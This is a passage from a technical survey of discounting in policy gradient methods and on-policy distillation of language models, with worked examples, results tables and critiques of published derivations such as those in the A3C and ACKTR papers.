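$G_\gamma$ is the exact gradient at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the pairs with $u = t$ remain, so a response of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 pairs instead of 500,500. For any $\gamma$ below 1, $G_\gamma$ is the usual policy update without the outer discount factor, with $-\ell_t$ as the reward and the sign reversed for minimisation. Fu and colleagues note on their project page that the underlying problem is a case of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The reward for a token is $\log q(y_t|c_t)$, and the entropy bonus has a temperature of 1.

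Thinking Machines Lab chose a discount of 0 for simplicity. In a side note to its article, the lab says that higher discounts are more mathematically correct but did not improve performance, though it gives no figures. A discount of 0 also lets training use unfinished responses, because a token's score is available as soon as the student has written it.

Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, points out that the token-level estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the divergence at each token when the preceding text is held fixed. It is generally biased for the gradient of the whole-sequence divergence, as are estimators that use discounted or truncated returns.

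### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. The teacher starts with A or B with equal probability. After A, it gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%. After B, it gives each 50%. The student always gives each second token 50%, and training can change only its probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ of starting with A.

After B, the student's second token matches the teacher's distribution exactly. After A, the average log-ratio of the second token is

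$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 1.614.$$

The student can reduce this cost only by starting with A less often. Including the first token, the discounted gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

$$G_\gamma = p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + 1.614\,\gamma\right],$$

which is zero at $p = \sigma(-1.614\,\gamma)$. Training with exact updates therefore ends at these points:

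| Discount | Probability of A | Whole-sequence divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

At a discount of 0, the student copies the teacher's first choice even though it cannot copy what the teacher does next. An intermediate discount gives a compromise that is optimal for neither the first token nor the whole sequence. The discount can also change the direction in which training moves $p$. At $p = 0.25$, training raises $p$ with a discount of 0 or 0.5 and lowers it with a discount of 1. If a student starts at the whole-sequence optimum and switches to a discount of 0, $p$ rises from 0.17 to 0.50, which raises the whole-sequence divergence from 0.51 to 0.81.

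A discount of 1 does not necessarily produce the better student. The teacher writes A followed by the 1% token in only 0.5% of responses, while the student does so in 25% of its responses at a discount of 0 and in 8% at a discount of 1. But raising the discount from 0 to 1 also cuts the student's share of A followed by the 99% token from 25% to 8%, and that sequence makes up almost half of the teacher's responses. If it is the only correct answer to a problem, the student trained with the biased gradient, at a discount of 0, solves the problem three times as often.

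### When the gap closes

If the student could also learn the second token after A, training at every discount would lead to the same solution, a student that matches the teacher everywhere. All log-ratios are then zero, so the update is zero too. With separate parameters for every prefix, this is the only point where the expected update is zero and all tokens have positive probability. No tokens follow the last one, so its expected update is zero only when the student matches the teacher there. The later log-ratios then drop out of the expected update for the token before it, and the same argument applies at each earlier token, back to the first.

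The update is still not a gradient when the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $D(\varphi)$ be the divergence of the second token after A, controlled by a new parameter $\varphi$. The two components of the update are $p(1-p)[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \gamma D(\varphi)]$ and $pD'(\varphi)$. The derivative of the first with respect to $\varphi$ is $\gamma$ times the derivative of the second with respect to $\theta$, the same mismatch as in the two-state task of Nota and Thomas. As in that task, training can still reach the right policy.

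The gap remains when the student cannot match the teacher, as in the example with the fixed second token. This is probably the normal case, since people often use distillation to make a smaller model. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that in a two-step problem of this kind, token-level training can end at a worse solution than whole-sequence training.

It can also stay when there are several teachers, even if the student is flexible enough to represent any distribution. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student that minimises its weighted average divergence from several teachers. For the whole-sequence reverse KL, the best probability of a next token is proportional to the product of two factors:

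- the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for that token;
- a continuation value, which sums the corresponding products of geometric means over every possible continuation.

A discount of 0 removes the continuation value. An example from Di and colleagues has two teachers, an expert with weight 0.9 and a second teacher with weight 0.1 that always gives each of two options a probability of 50%. The expert gives the correct first token 99%. If the response starts correctly, the expert also gives one option 99% at every later position, but after a wrong start it gives each option 50%. After the first token, the teachers therefore disagree only if the response started correctly, and this disagreement lowers the continuation value by about 6% per token.

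When the response is one token long, the best student starts correctly with a probability of 98.4%. At 40 tokens this falls to about 84.5%, and from 68 tokens on, the wrong start is more likely. With a discount of 0, the probability stays at 98.4% for any length. In this example, including the terms that a discount of 0 omits lowers the average divergence but makes the student less likely to choose the first token the expert favors. Di and colleagues offer this reversal as a possible reason why on-policy distillation is fragile on long responses. It can explain fragility in programs that use the whole-sequence gradient, but not in the common ones that leave the continuations out.

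Leaving out the terms for later tokens can also lose useful information. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) considers a model that learns from itself, with several demonstrations guiding the teacher. Some similarities between a response and the demonstrations may be visible only over the whole response, so a teacher that scores one token at a time can miss them.

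The problem with several teachers can also arise with only one external teacher. Di and colleagues point out that one can treat a reference model as an additional teacher. Training with an external teacher and a penalty for moving away from the starting model is then a two-teacher problem, so token-level and whole-sequence training generally have different optima.

### Noise and the length of the response

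The main argument for a discount of 0 is that estimates of the exact gradient are too noisy. In an analysis first published in March 2026, Fu and colleagues support this argument with worst-case bounds and a small experiment.

The bounds hold when no log-ratio exceeds $B_\ell$ in absolute value and no vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)$ is longer than $B_s$. The token-level estimate adds up $T$ products, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, so its length is at most $T B_\ell B_s$ and its variance is at most $T^2 B_\ell^2 B_s^2$. The whole-sequence estimate multiplies a sum of $T$ log-ratios by a sum of $T$ vectors, which gives a variance bound of $T^4 B_\ell^2 B_s^2$. For 1,000 tokens, the second variance bound is a million times the first.

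The actual difference may be much smaller. If the log-ratios and vectors were all independent and averaged zero, the variances would grow like $T$ and $T^2/2$, and their ratio at 1,000 tokens would be about 500. The variance bound grows like $T^4$ only at a discount of 1. For a fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted return-to-go is at most $B_\ell/(1-\gamma)$, so the variance bound grows like $T^2$, as the token-level bound does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 100 times the token-level bound for responses of any length.

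In the experiment, a student with about 4,000 parameters learned two mirror-image movement tasks on a line, one from $+2$ to $-3$ and the other from $-2$ to $+3$. It took the task, its position and the time as inputs and output a normal distribution for the next move. Fu and colleagues trained a separate teacher for each task with REINFORCE, then distilled both into the shared student at discounts of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To measure gradient noise, they split each batch of 64 trajectories into 8 parts and compared the gradients of the parts.

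The variance rose sharply early in training at every discount. Later it usually stayed higher at larger discounts. In several runs at 0.75 and 1, it was ten to more than a hundred times the variance at small discounts. At a discount of 0, the student consistently moved towards both targets. At intermediate discounts, its movements were similar but more spread out. At 1, it often drifted in the wrong direction and settled in a poor region.

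The average direction at a discount of 1 is the exact gradient, so noise is the likely cause of the drift. Subtracting a baseline, any quantity that depends only on the text so far, can reduce that noise without discounting later rewards, and Zhang notes that it leaves the average update unchanged. The estimator that Fu and colleagues define has no baseline, so their experiment compares a discount of 0 with an especially noisy estimate of the exact gradient. The result supports their advice to "keep supervision token-level to control variance" for programs without such corrections.

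### An argument that does not depend on noise

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, make a stronger case for token-level training. They prove that the exact whole-sequence gradient at a given prefix $c$ equals the token-level gradient towards an altered teacher, whose probability for token $v$ is proportional to

$$q(v|c)\,\exp(-D(c,v)).$$

Here $D(c,v)$ is the current divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after $v$. In the two-token example, the altered teacher gives A a weight of $0.5\,e^{-1.614} = 0.0995$ and B a weight of 0.5, so A has a probability of 0.17, as in the table. The student therefore learns to prefer tokens after which it already agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher would choose them. Strauss and colleagues call this a future agreement bias. (It is a property of the exact gradient, so an unbiased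 estimator has it too.)

A binary tree shows how much harm this preference can do during training. The student chooses A or B 15 times, and only an unbroken sequence of A's is correct. The teacher chooses A with probability 99.99% at the first step and at every step after an initial A, but chooses A and B with equal probability after an initial B. The student initially chooses A and B with equal probability at every step, so it already agrees with the teacher after an initial B. After an initial A, its divergence from the teacher over the remaining 14 choices is about 54.8. This outweighs the teacher's preference for A at the first step, which contributes only $\log 9{,}999 \approx 9.2$, so the exact gradient pushes the student towards B.

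Strauss and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task. Whole-sequence training made the student almost certain to choose B and corrected this mistake only after the student had learned the later positions. Token-level training quickly reached the teacher's success rate. They also prove a version of this result for a tabular student, a tree of depth $L$ and a teacher that chooses B with probability $e^{-L}$. Token-level training needs on the order of $L\log L$ updates, while whole-sequence training needs a number exponential in $L^2$. Both methods have the same optimum in this task because the student can match the teacher exactly, but whole-sequence training can take exponentially long to reach it.

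Strauss and colleagues also found the effect in a more practical setting. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. With whole-sequence training, the student came to refuse nearly all of the harmless requests, while token-level training moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal has begun, whereas a helpful answer can continue in many ways. The result also held for a pair of Gemma models.

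The preference for agreement can help. When a problem has several solutions and the student can already carry out one reliably, whole-sequence training can favour that one, while token-level training pushes the student towards the solution the teacher is most likely to produce. Strauss and colleagues prove this for a modified tree and demonstrate it on arithmetic. The better discount therefore depends on whether the responses the student can easily imitate are also good.

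### Improving the score of each token

Even with a discount of 0, the score of a single sampled token can be a poor guide. Fu and colleagues describe three problems in mathematical training:

- The student gives most sampled tokens a higher probability than the teacher does, so training makes most of them rarer. Learning then depends on the few tokens that the teacher rates higher, often filler words.
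- The teacher can give high probabilities to the tokens of a repetitive loop, because repetition is predictable once the student has started it.
- Two models may split the same text into tokens differently, and the teacher then penalises text that it would have written itself.

Thinking Machines Lab claims that this kind of score is "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. The second problem qualifies this claim. The teacher's probabilities depend on the text so far, and a loop can be probable after a text that the teacher would hardly ever have produced.

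Fu and colleagues propose comparing the student and teacher on the teacher's 32 most probable next tokens instead of only on the sampled token. They rescale each model's probabilities for these 32 tokens to sum to 1, then compute the reverse KL divergence over them. They also stop the student from sampling very improbable tokens, and in some runs they mask special tokens that the two models treat differently. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained either on mathematics alone or alternately on mathematics and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

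| Training signal | Mathematics alone | Mathematics, mixed training | ALFWorld, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 | 90.6 |
| Sampled token, with masking | 40.7 | 36.6 | 93.8 |
| Top 32 tokens | 41.7 | 41.7 | 95.3 |
| Top 32 tokens, with masking | 41.5 | 38.6 | 97.7 |

The 19.8% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 34.8 to 41.7 in mixed training. For mathematics alone, masking a few special tokens closes most of the gap between the old method and the new one. The new method's parts also depend on each other. On AIME'24, with 32 attempts per problem, the 32-token comparison alone scored 17.7, below the sampled-token method's 20.4. When the student also avoided very improbable tokens, the scores were 23.6 and 21.6 respectively. Removing the rescaling made training collapse.

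This fix leaves the discount at 0. It replaces a noisy estimate of the divergence at each token with a more detailed comparison, but tokens outside the teacher's top 32 receive no direct gradient, so it also departs from the full reverse KL in this way. The experiments on language models do not compare discounts, so that paper's support for a discount of 0 comes from the bounds and the movement tasks.

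Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, correct a different error in the score. They write the credit for each token as a discounted return-to-go, then set the discount to 0. Most programs treat the score as a constant when they differentiate, which omits the product-rule term containing the score's derivative. That term averages to zero for the reverse KL, but not for other divergences. For the forward KL, these programs multiply $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by $-u\log u$ instead of the correct factor $u$, where $u$ is the teacher's probability of the token divided by the student's.

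Suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Without the correction, the factors are $-0.75$ and $+0.37$, so training moves the student away from the token that the teacher prefers. The correct factors are 1.6 and 0.4, which move the student toward that token.

The results fit this calculation. Without the correction, training with the forward KL left the student below its starting score in mathematics and at zero on a test of tool use. With the correction, the average in mathematics rose from 38.4% to 46.4%, and tool use rose from 24.6% to 59.0%. Scores from training with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which lies between the two KL divergences, also recovered, to 48.9% and 60.3%. The reverse KL had already reached 49.0% and 60.0% without the correction. Zhao and colleagues call their corrected gradient faithful, but it is faithful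 only to the divergence at each token with the text so far held fixed. In the two-token example, it would still lead to a probability of 0.50 for A.

### Credit for later tokens in larger models

Some recent methods restore part of the missing credit, a change that had already helped in Tang and Munos's distillation experiment. In *β-OPSD*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call token-level updates "myopic" and use a discounted return-to-go instead. The teacher is the same model as the student but is given extra information, such as a worked solution. They acknowledge that only a discount of 1 recovers the exact gradient, but choose a lower one so that returns on long responses don't become too large. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores in competition mathematics by up to 9.16 percentage points. The discount explains only part of this gain, because the method also replaces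 the teacher with a gradually changing mixture of the teacher and a reference model.

The largest gains come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*. Their method computes one score for a whole response, a weighted average of its log-ratios with a discount of 0.99 and the sign reversed, so that a higher score is better. It then compares this score with those of other responses to the same prompt and gives every token in the response the same credit. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for five pairs of Qwen3 models:

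| Teacher and student | Token-level | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base to 1.7B base | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| 4B instruct to 1.7B instruct | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| 32B instruct to 1.7B instruct | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| 4B reasoning mode to 1.7B base | 8.4 (collapsed) | 29.6 |
| 32B reasoning mode to 1.7B base | 10.1 (collapsed) | 24.5 |

This is the best evidence against the view that later scores are too noisy to be useful. However, the token-level baseline also lacked the comparison between responses, which reduces noise and rescales the updates. A run with token-level credit and the same rescaling would separate the two effects. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a discount of 1 with everything else unchanged. Performance rose at first and then fell, while the responses kept getting longer. They suspect that repetitive late passages, which the teacher predicts easily, raised the average score, as in the loops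 that Fu and colleagues observed.

The discount in GR-OPD also works differently from the one in $G_\gamma$. It starts at the beginning of the response, so the log-ratio at token $u$ has a weight of $\gamma^{u-1}$. For responses of equal length, the log-ratios before token $t$ again drop out on average, and each later one keeps a weight of

$$\gamma^{u-1} = \gamma^{t-1}\,\gamma^{u-t}.$$

The first factor on the right is the outer discount factor that most policy gradient code omits. Because this factor is present, the expected update before rescaling and clipping is proportional to the gradient of an actual objective, a divergence that gives less weight to later tokens.

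The discount of 0.99 puts most of the weight on the first 100 tokens, although responses in these experiments could reach 28,672 tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues justify discounting by showing that undiscounted scores distinguish correct from incorrect responses best when they cover the first 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. But a token at position 1,500 has a weight of about 0.0000003, so most of the text they found informative contributes almost nothing to the discounted score.

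## When a discounted reward stands in for an undiscounted goal

An algorithm can find the best policy for its discounted objective and still miss its designers' goal, if that goal gives distant rewards full weight. In a finite task, a discount factor close enough to 1 removes the conflict. How close it must be depends on details that designers rarely know, such as the probabilities of rare events.

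### The threshold discount

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state for all discount factors close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that every policy that is optimal for the discounted objective is Blackwell optimal when the discount factor is above a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest average reward in continuing tasks, and the highest undiscounted return in tasks where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

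The proof compares policies in pairs. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also a ratio of this kind, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, there is a discount factor below 1 above which no two of them change order.

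The best policy can change several times before that point. In one example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent makes a single choice. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 immediately, and $a_2$ gives 6 after one step and $-8$ after two. The best choice is $a_1$ when $\gamma$ is below 1/4, $a_2$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and $a_1$ again above 1/2. They also prove that two policies can be made to switch order at any chosen set of discounts, as long as the number of discounts is even. So even if the best policy seems to have stopped changing as $\gamma$ rises, it may change again at a higher $\gamma$.

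### Why the threshold is usually unknown

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a task, restated here with rewards instead of costs, in which the discount factor $\gamma$ must be extremely close to 1 before the best discounted policy also maximizes average reward. The agent can wait, with a reward of 0, or give up 1 unit of reward to try for a prize of 1 per step forever. With ten states, an attempt succeeds only if nine random events, each with a probability of 1/10, happen in a row. An agent that keeps trying eventually wins and has an average reward of 1, while one that waits has an average reward of 0. But an attempt succeeds with a probability of only $10^{-9}$, and the prize has a discounted value of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so trying beats waiting only if $1-\gamma$ is below about $10^{-9}$. At $\gamma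 = 0.999999$, the best discounted policy is to wait forever.

The threshold can be bounded when rewards are whole numbers and transition probabilities are multiples of $1/M$. For ten states, $M = 10$ and rewards of at most 1 in size, the general bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik only guarantees that a discount within about $10^{-553}$ of 1 is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues improve this to about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is much closer to what the prize task requires but still of little use for learning from samples. Without a known $M$ there is no such bound, because making the prize less likely can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 1. Rare random events are the main obstacle. If all transitions are deterministic and only the average reward matters, an older bound that Allamigeon and colleagues cite requires $1/(1-\gamma)$ to be only about 8,000 for a task of this size.

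### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount deliberately, to make language models reason in fewer tokens. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct response of $\tau$ tokens then has a discounted return of $\gamma^{\tau-1}$. For a policy with accuracy $p$ whose correct responses have a mean length of $L$,

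$$J_\gamma = p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big) + \text{a remainder of order } (1-\gamma)^2.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, accuracy takes priority over response length. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy in its class and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. If the class is finite, every discounted-optimal policy again has this property when $\gamma$ is above some threshold.

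Suppose that one policy is 90% accurate with 1,000-token responses and another is 80% accurate with 200-token responses. The discounted objective prefers the first if $0.9\,\gamma^{1000} > 0.8\,\gamma^{200}$, which means

$$\gamma > (8/9)^{1/800} \approx 0.99985.$$

At $\gamma = 0.999$, the longer, more accurate policy scores about 0.33 and the short one about 0.65, so perfect optimisation selects the short one. At 0.9999 they score 0.81 and 0.78, so it selects the more accurate one. If the short policy were 89% accurate, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.999986 for this to happen. The threshold depends on how close the next-best policies are to the best one, which nobody knows before training.

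The theorem does not cover the length of wrong responses, which earn no reward. A small penalty for every token, which Ayoub and colleagues treat as equivalent to discounting, does depend on that length. Suppose two policies are both 50% accurate. The first uses 100 tokens when it is right and 1,000 when it is wrong, and the second always uses 200. Discounting favours the first, but a penalty per token favours the second, whose overall mean length is 200 instead of 550.

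The assumption of a finite class is a bigger gap, because a neural network's parameters vary continuously and there may then be no threshold for $\gamma$. Suppose a parameter $x$ gives an accuracy of $0.9 - x^2$ and a length of $1{,}000(1-x)$ tokens. Near $x = 0$, a small increase in $x$ barely lowers accuracy but shortens every response, so the best $x$ is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ it is about 0.045, which gives 955 tokens and an accuracy of 89.8%. The loss in accuracy is small and shrinks with the square of $1-\gamma$, but accuracy no longer takes strict priority over length.

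Ayoub and colleagues restrict the problem to finitely many policies by considering the deployed model, which always picks its most probable token. However, training improves the average return of sampled responses, and the policy that does best when sampled may not necessarily do best when it always picks the most probable token. Their explicit bound on the threshold also depends on the number of possible token sequences, which is far too large for the bound to suggest a usable discount.

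### What the implemented method does

The program multiplies the correctness reward by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ counts only the reasoning tokens, and leaves a separate formatting reward undiscounted. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5% to 1%, and the model sometimes dropped required tags or even zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also kept the model from learning to stop before it had reasoned by adding a KL penalty towards a reference model, which they periodically replaced with the current model.

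They trained with GRPO and, as in GR-OPD, the discount counts from the start of the response, so no outer discount factor is missing. But standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which undermines the idea that length only breaks ties. In a group of two correct responses with 1,000 and 1,100 reasoning tokens, the rewards differ by about 0.009 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 0.001 at 0.99999, but after the division the shorter response has nearly the same advantage in both cases. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 therefore hardly weakens the pressure toward shorter responses in groups where every response is correct.

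These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and mean length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
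| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

The shorter responses are a clear and useful result. The equal accuracy is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Ayoub and colleagues selected for it. Among the discount factors whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run, they reported the one with the shortest responses. Where shorter responses would have meant less training data, they also equalized the number of training tokens, for instance by generating more responses for the discounted model. The gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two of its 30 problems. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, lower discount factors reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, as the worked example suggests.

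### Goals written in temporal logic

Some goals have no natural reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express requirements on an infinite trajectory, such as "always eventually reach A and never enter B". The goal is then to maximise the probability that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the trajectory. For this formula, the automaton enters an accepting state whenever the agent reaches A, and enters a rejecting state permanently once the agent enters B. A trajectory satisfies the formula if it makes the automaton visit accepting states infinitely often. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its own and earns rewards for accepting states.

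In the scheme of *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020), an accepting state pays $1-b$ and discounts what follows by $b$. Every other state pays nothing and discounts by $\gamma$. A trajectory that stays in accepting states forever is worth exactly 1. Other trajectories can be worth far more or less than they should be:

| Trajectory | Satisfies the formula | $b=0.9$, $\gamma=0.99$ | $b=0.99$, $\gamma=0.99$ | $b=0.99$, $\gamma=0.9999$ |
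|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then ten other steps, repeated forever | Yes | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| A ten times in a row, then B | No | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the first pair of discounts, the agent prefers the trajectory that breaks the rule. Raising $b$ alone reduces the reward for failure, but it also reduces the reward for slow success. Both discounts have to approach 1, $\gamma$ faster than $b$, so that $(1-\gamma)/(1-b)$ goes to zero. In that limit the value of a policy equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

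Several papers set $\gamma$ to exactly 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) and *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) both point out that the Bellman equation can then have several solutions. In a trap that gives no reward and leads only back to itself, the equation reduces to $V = V$, so a critic could assign the trap a value of 1 without any error to correct.

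In a finite task, discount factors below the limit are enough. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, proves this for a family of reward functions in which the reward $1-b$ can change with the number of accepting states visited so far. Shao also suggests setting the largest value of $1-b$ to $1/C$, where $C$ is the average number of accepting states a failing agent visits before its failure becomes certain.

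This choice is not always safe. Suppose one action leads to A ten times and then into B, while another has an equal chance of leading straight into B or to a place where the agent can stay at A forever. The rule allows a reward of 1/10, which makes the first action worth 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses the first and is certain to fail. A reward of 0.01 would correct this, but how small the reward must be depends on the gap between the policies' success probabilities. Shao's general estimate of $C$, the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, can also be far too low. In a ten-state chain like the one in the prize task, but with an accepting start and failure in place of the prize, the estimate is 100 and the true average is $10^9$.

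Shao used a model checker to compute each learned policy's exact probability of satisfying the formula, so the scores measured the real goal. On a small grid with a random gate, learning reached the best policy with a reward limit of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, but not when $\gamma$ was 0.9 or the limit was 0.5.

### Unknown probabilities and learnability

No choice of $\gamma$ works for every task of a given size. Suppose the goal is to reach A eventually, with a reward of 1 on arrival. One action succeeds with probability $q$ at each step and can be repeated until it does. The other succeeds immediately half the time and otherwise ends in a trap. The first is always better for the real goal, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the second has the higher discounted value whenever $q$ is below about 0.0099. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues,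 2021) proves more generally that no translation of LTL into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in every task without using the transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on a finite memory of the past.

Average reward works better than discounted reward here. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that ω-regular objectives can be translated into average reward if the rewards have a finite memory. Memory is necessary because an instruction such as "visit the petrol station exactly once" concerns a single event, which has no effect on a long-run average. The paper's learning algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems and finds the best policy only in the limit. This is similar to Nota's analysis, in which $\gamma$ rises during training.

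For most LTL formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps always decides whether the formula holds. "Eventually reach A" fails this test. In their example, one of two actions leads to the goal with probability $q$ per step and the other leads to a trap with probability $q$. Otherwise nothing happens. If $q = 10^{-8}$, an agent that takes a million steps has about a 1% chance of seeing the goal or the trap. If it sees neither, it has to guess which action to use, and if it guesses wrong it never reaches the goal.

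Discounted rewards do allow such guarantees, and the same example shows why. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the right action is worth only about $10^{-6}$, so a wrong guess barely lowers the discounted objective. The guarantee holds because the goal carries so little weight in the surrogate. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the existing reward schemes as matching the logical goal only "in an unreachable limit" of their settings. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the discount into the logic, which makes promptness part of the specification. This changes the goal, which is reasonable when late success is worth less.

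### Limits on total cost

A discount can weaken a safety limit in the same way. Suppose an agent can incur a cost of up to 1 at each of 1,000 steps, and its designers want the total to stay below 25. If they limit the discounted cost instead, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that incurs the full cost at only the last 100 steps has a discounted cost of 0.0075, although its total cost is 100.

Lowering the discounted limit is a poor remedy. It would have to be about 0.001 to rule out every total above 25, and a single cost of 1 anywhere in roughly the first 680 steps would then exceed it. If the episode's length is known, the program can add up the costs without discounting them.

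## How to state the gap between theorem and algorithm

Researchers can safely use a surrogate objective or an inexact update if they know how it differs from the one in the theorem. Some of the most cited papers on policy gradient methods misstate this difference or leave it out.

### Eight papers behind one library

Nota and Thomas examined the papers behind every policy gradient algorithm in stable-baselines, a popular code library. Choosing the papers themselves could have biased the sample. The library had eight such algorithms: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. For each one, they read the pseudocode, the background and theory sections, and several public implementations. For five of the eight, these included code from the original researchers or their organisations. They found that:

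- All eight algorithms omit explicit outer discounting from the policy's update.
- Only one of the eight papers draws attention to this.
- Two papers, on A3C and ACKTR, contain false statements about a gradient. A third, on SAC, overstates a result that it cites.
- Two more present the discounted gradient and then an update without the outer factor, and do not explain how the two are related. A sixth contains claims that Nota and Thomas consider misleading but not strictly false.

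The survey covers a small sample of deep reinforcement learning papers and dates from 2020, so it is weak evidence about how common such errors are now. Whether a statement is "misleading" is also partly a matter of taste. But these papers were not obscure (the one on A3C had 2,859 citations by February 2020), and anyone can check the false statements.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), the A3C paper, defines the return from step $t$, written $G_t$ here, as the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. Its background section then states that the REINFORCE direction $\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\,G_t$ "is an unbiased estimate of" $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G_t]$. However, this direction accounts only for the action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}[G_t]$ also depends on the policy's later actions and, through the state at step $t$, on its earlier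 ones.

The two-state task described earlier shows the difference. With $\gamma = 0.5$, both parameters at 0, and a return of 0 from step 1 if the episode has already ended, the numbers are:

| Step | Average REINFORCE direction | Gradient of the expected return from that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.0625,\ 0)$ | $(0.0625,\ 0.0625)$ |
| 1 | $(0,\ 0.125)$ | $(0.125,\ 0.125)$ |

The claim is false at both steps. Adding the two directions gives $(0.0625, 0.125)$, the update without the outer factor. Multiplying the direction at step 1 by $\gamma$ before adding gives $(0.0625, 0.0625)$, the gradient of the discounted objective. It would be correct to write that the sum of $\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\,G_t$ over an episode is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G_0]$. The original sentence is true when episodes last a single step.

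In fairness, the sentence is about REINFORCE, and Mnih and colleagues describe policy-based methods in general as "typically approximate" gradient ascent. A3C adds a learned critic, returns cut off after a few time steps, an entropy bonus and an optimiser that rescales the updates, so even a correct sentence about REINFORCE would have established little about A3C.

### How a formula loses its conditions

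The error in the ACKTR paper came about differently. ACKTR is a variation of A3C that estimates the natural gradient. Its paper takes a formula for the ordinary gradient from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), where the objective is the undiscounted return and the formula is exact if the advantages are undiscounted too. The ACKTR paper keeps the formula but changes the objective to the discounted return, which makes the equation false without the factor $\gamma^t$.

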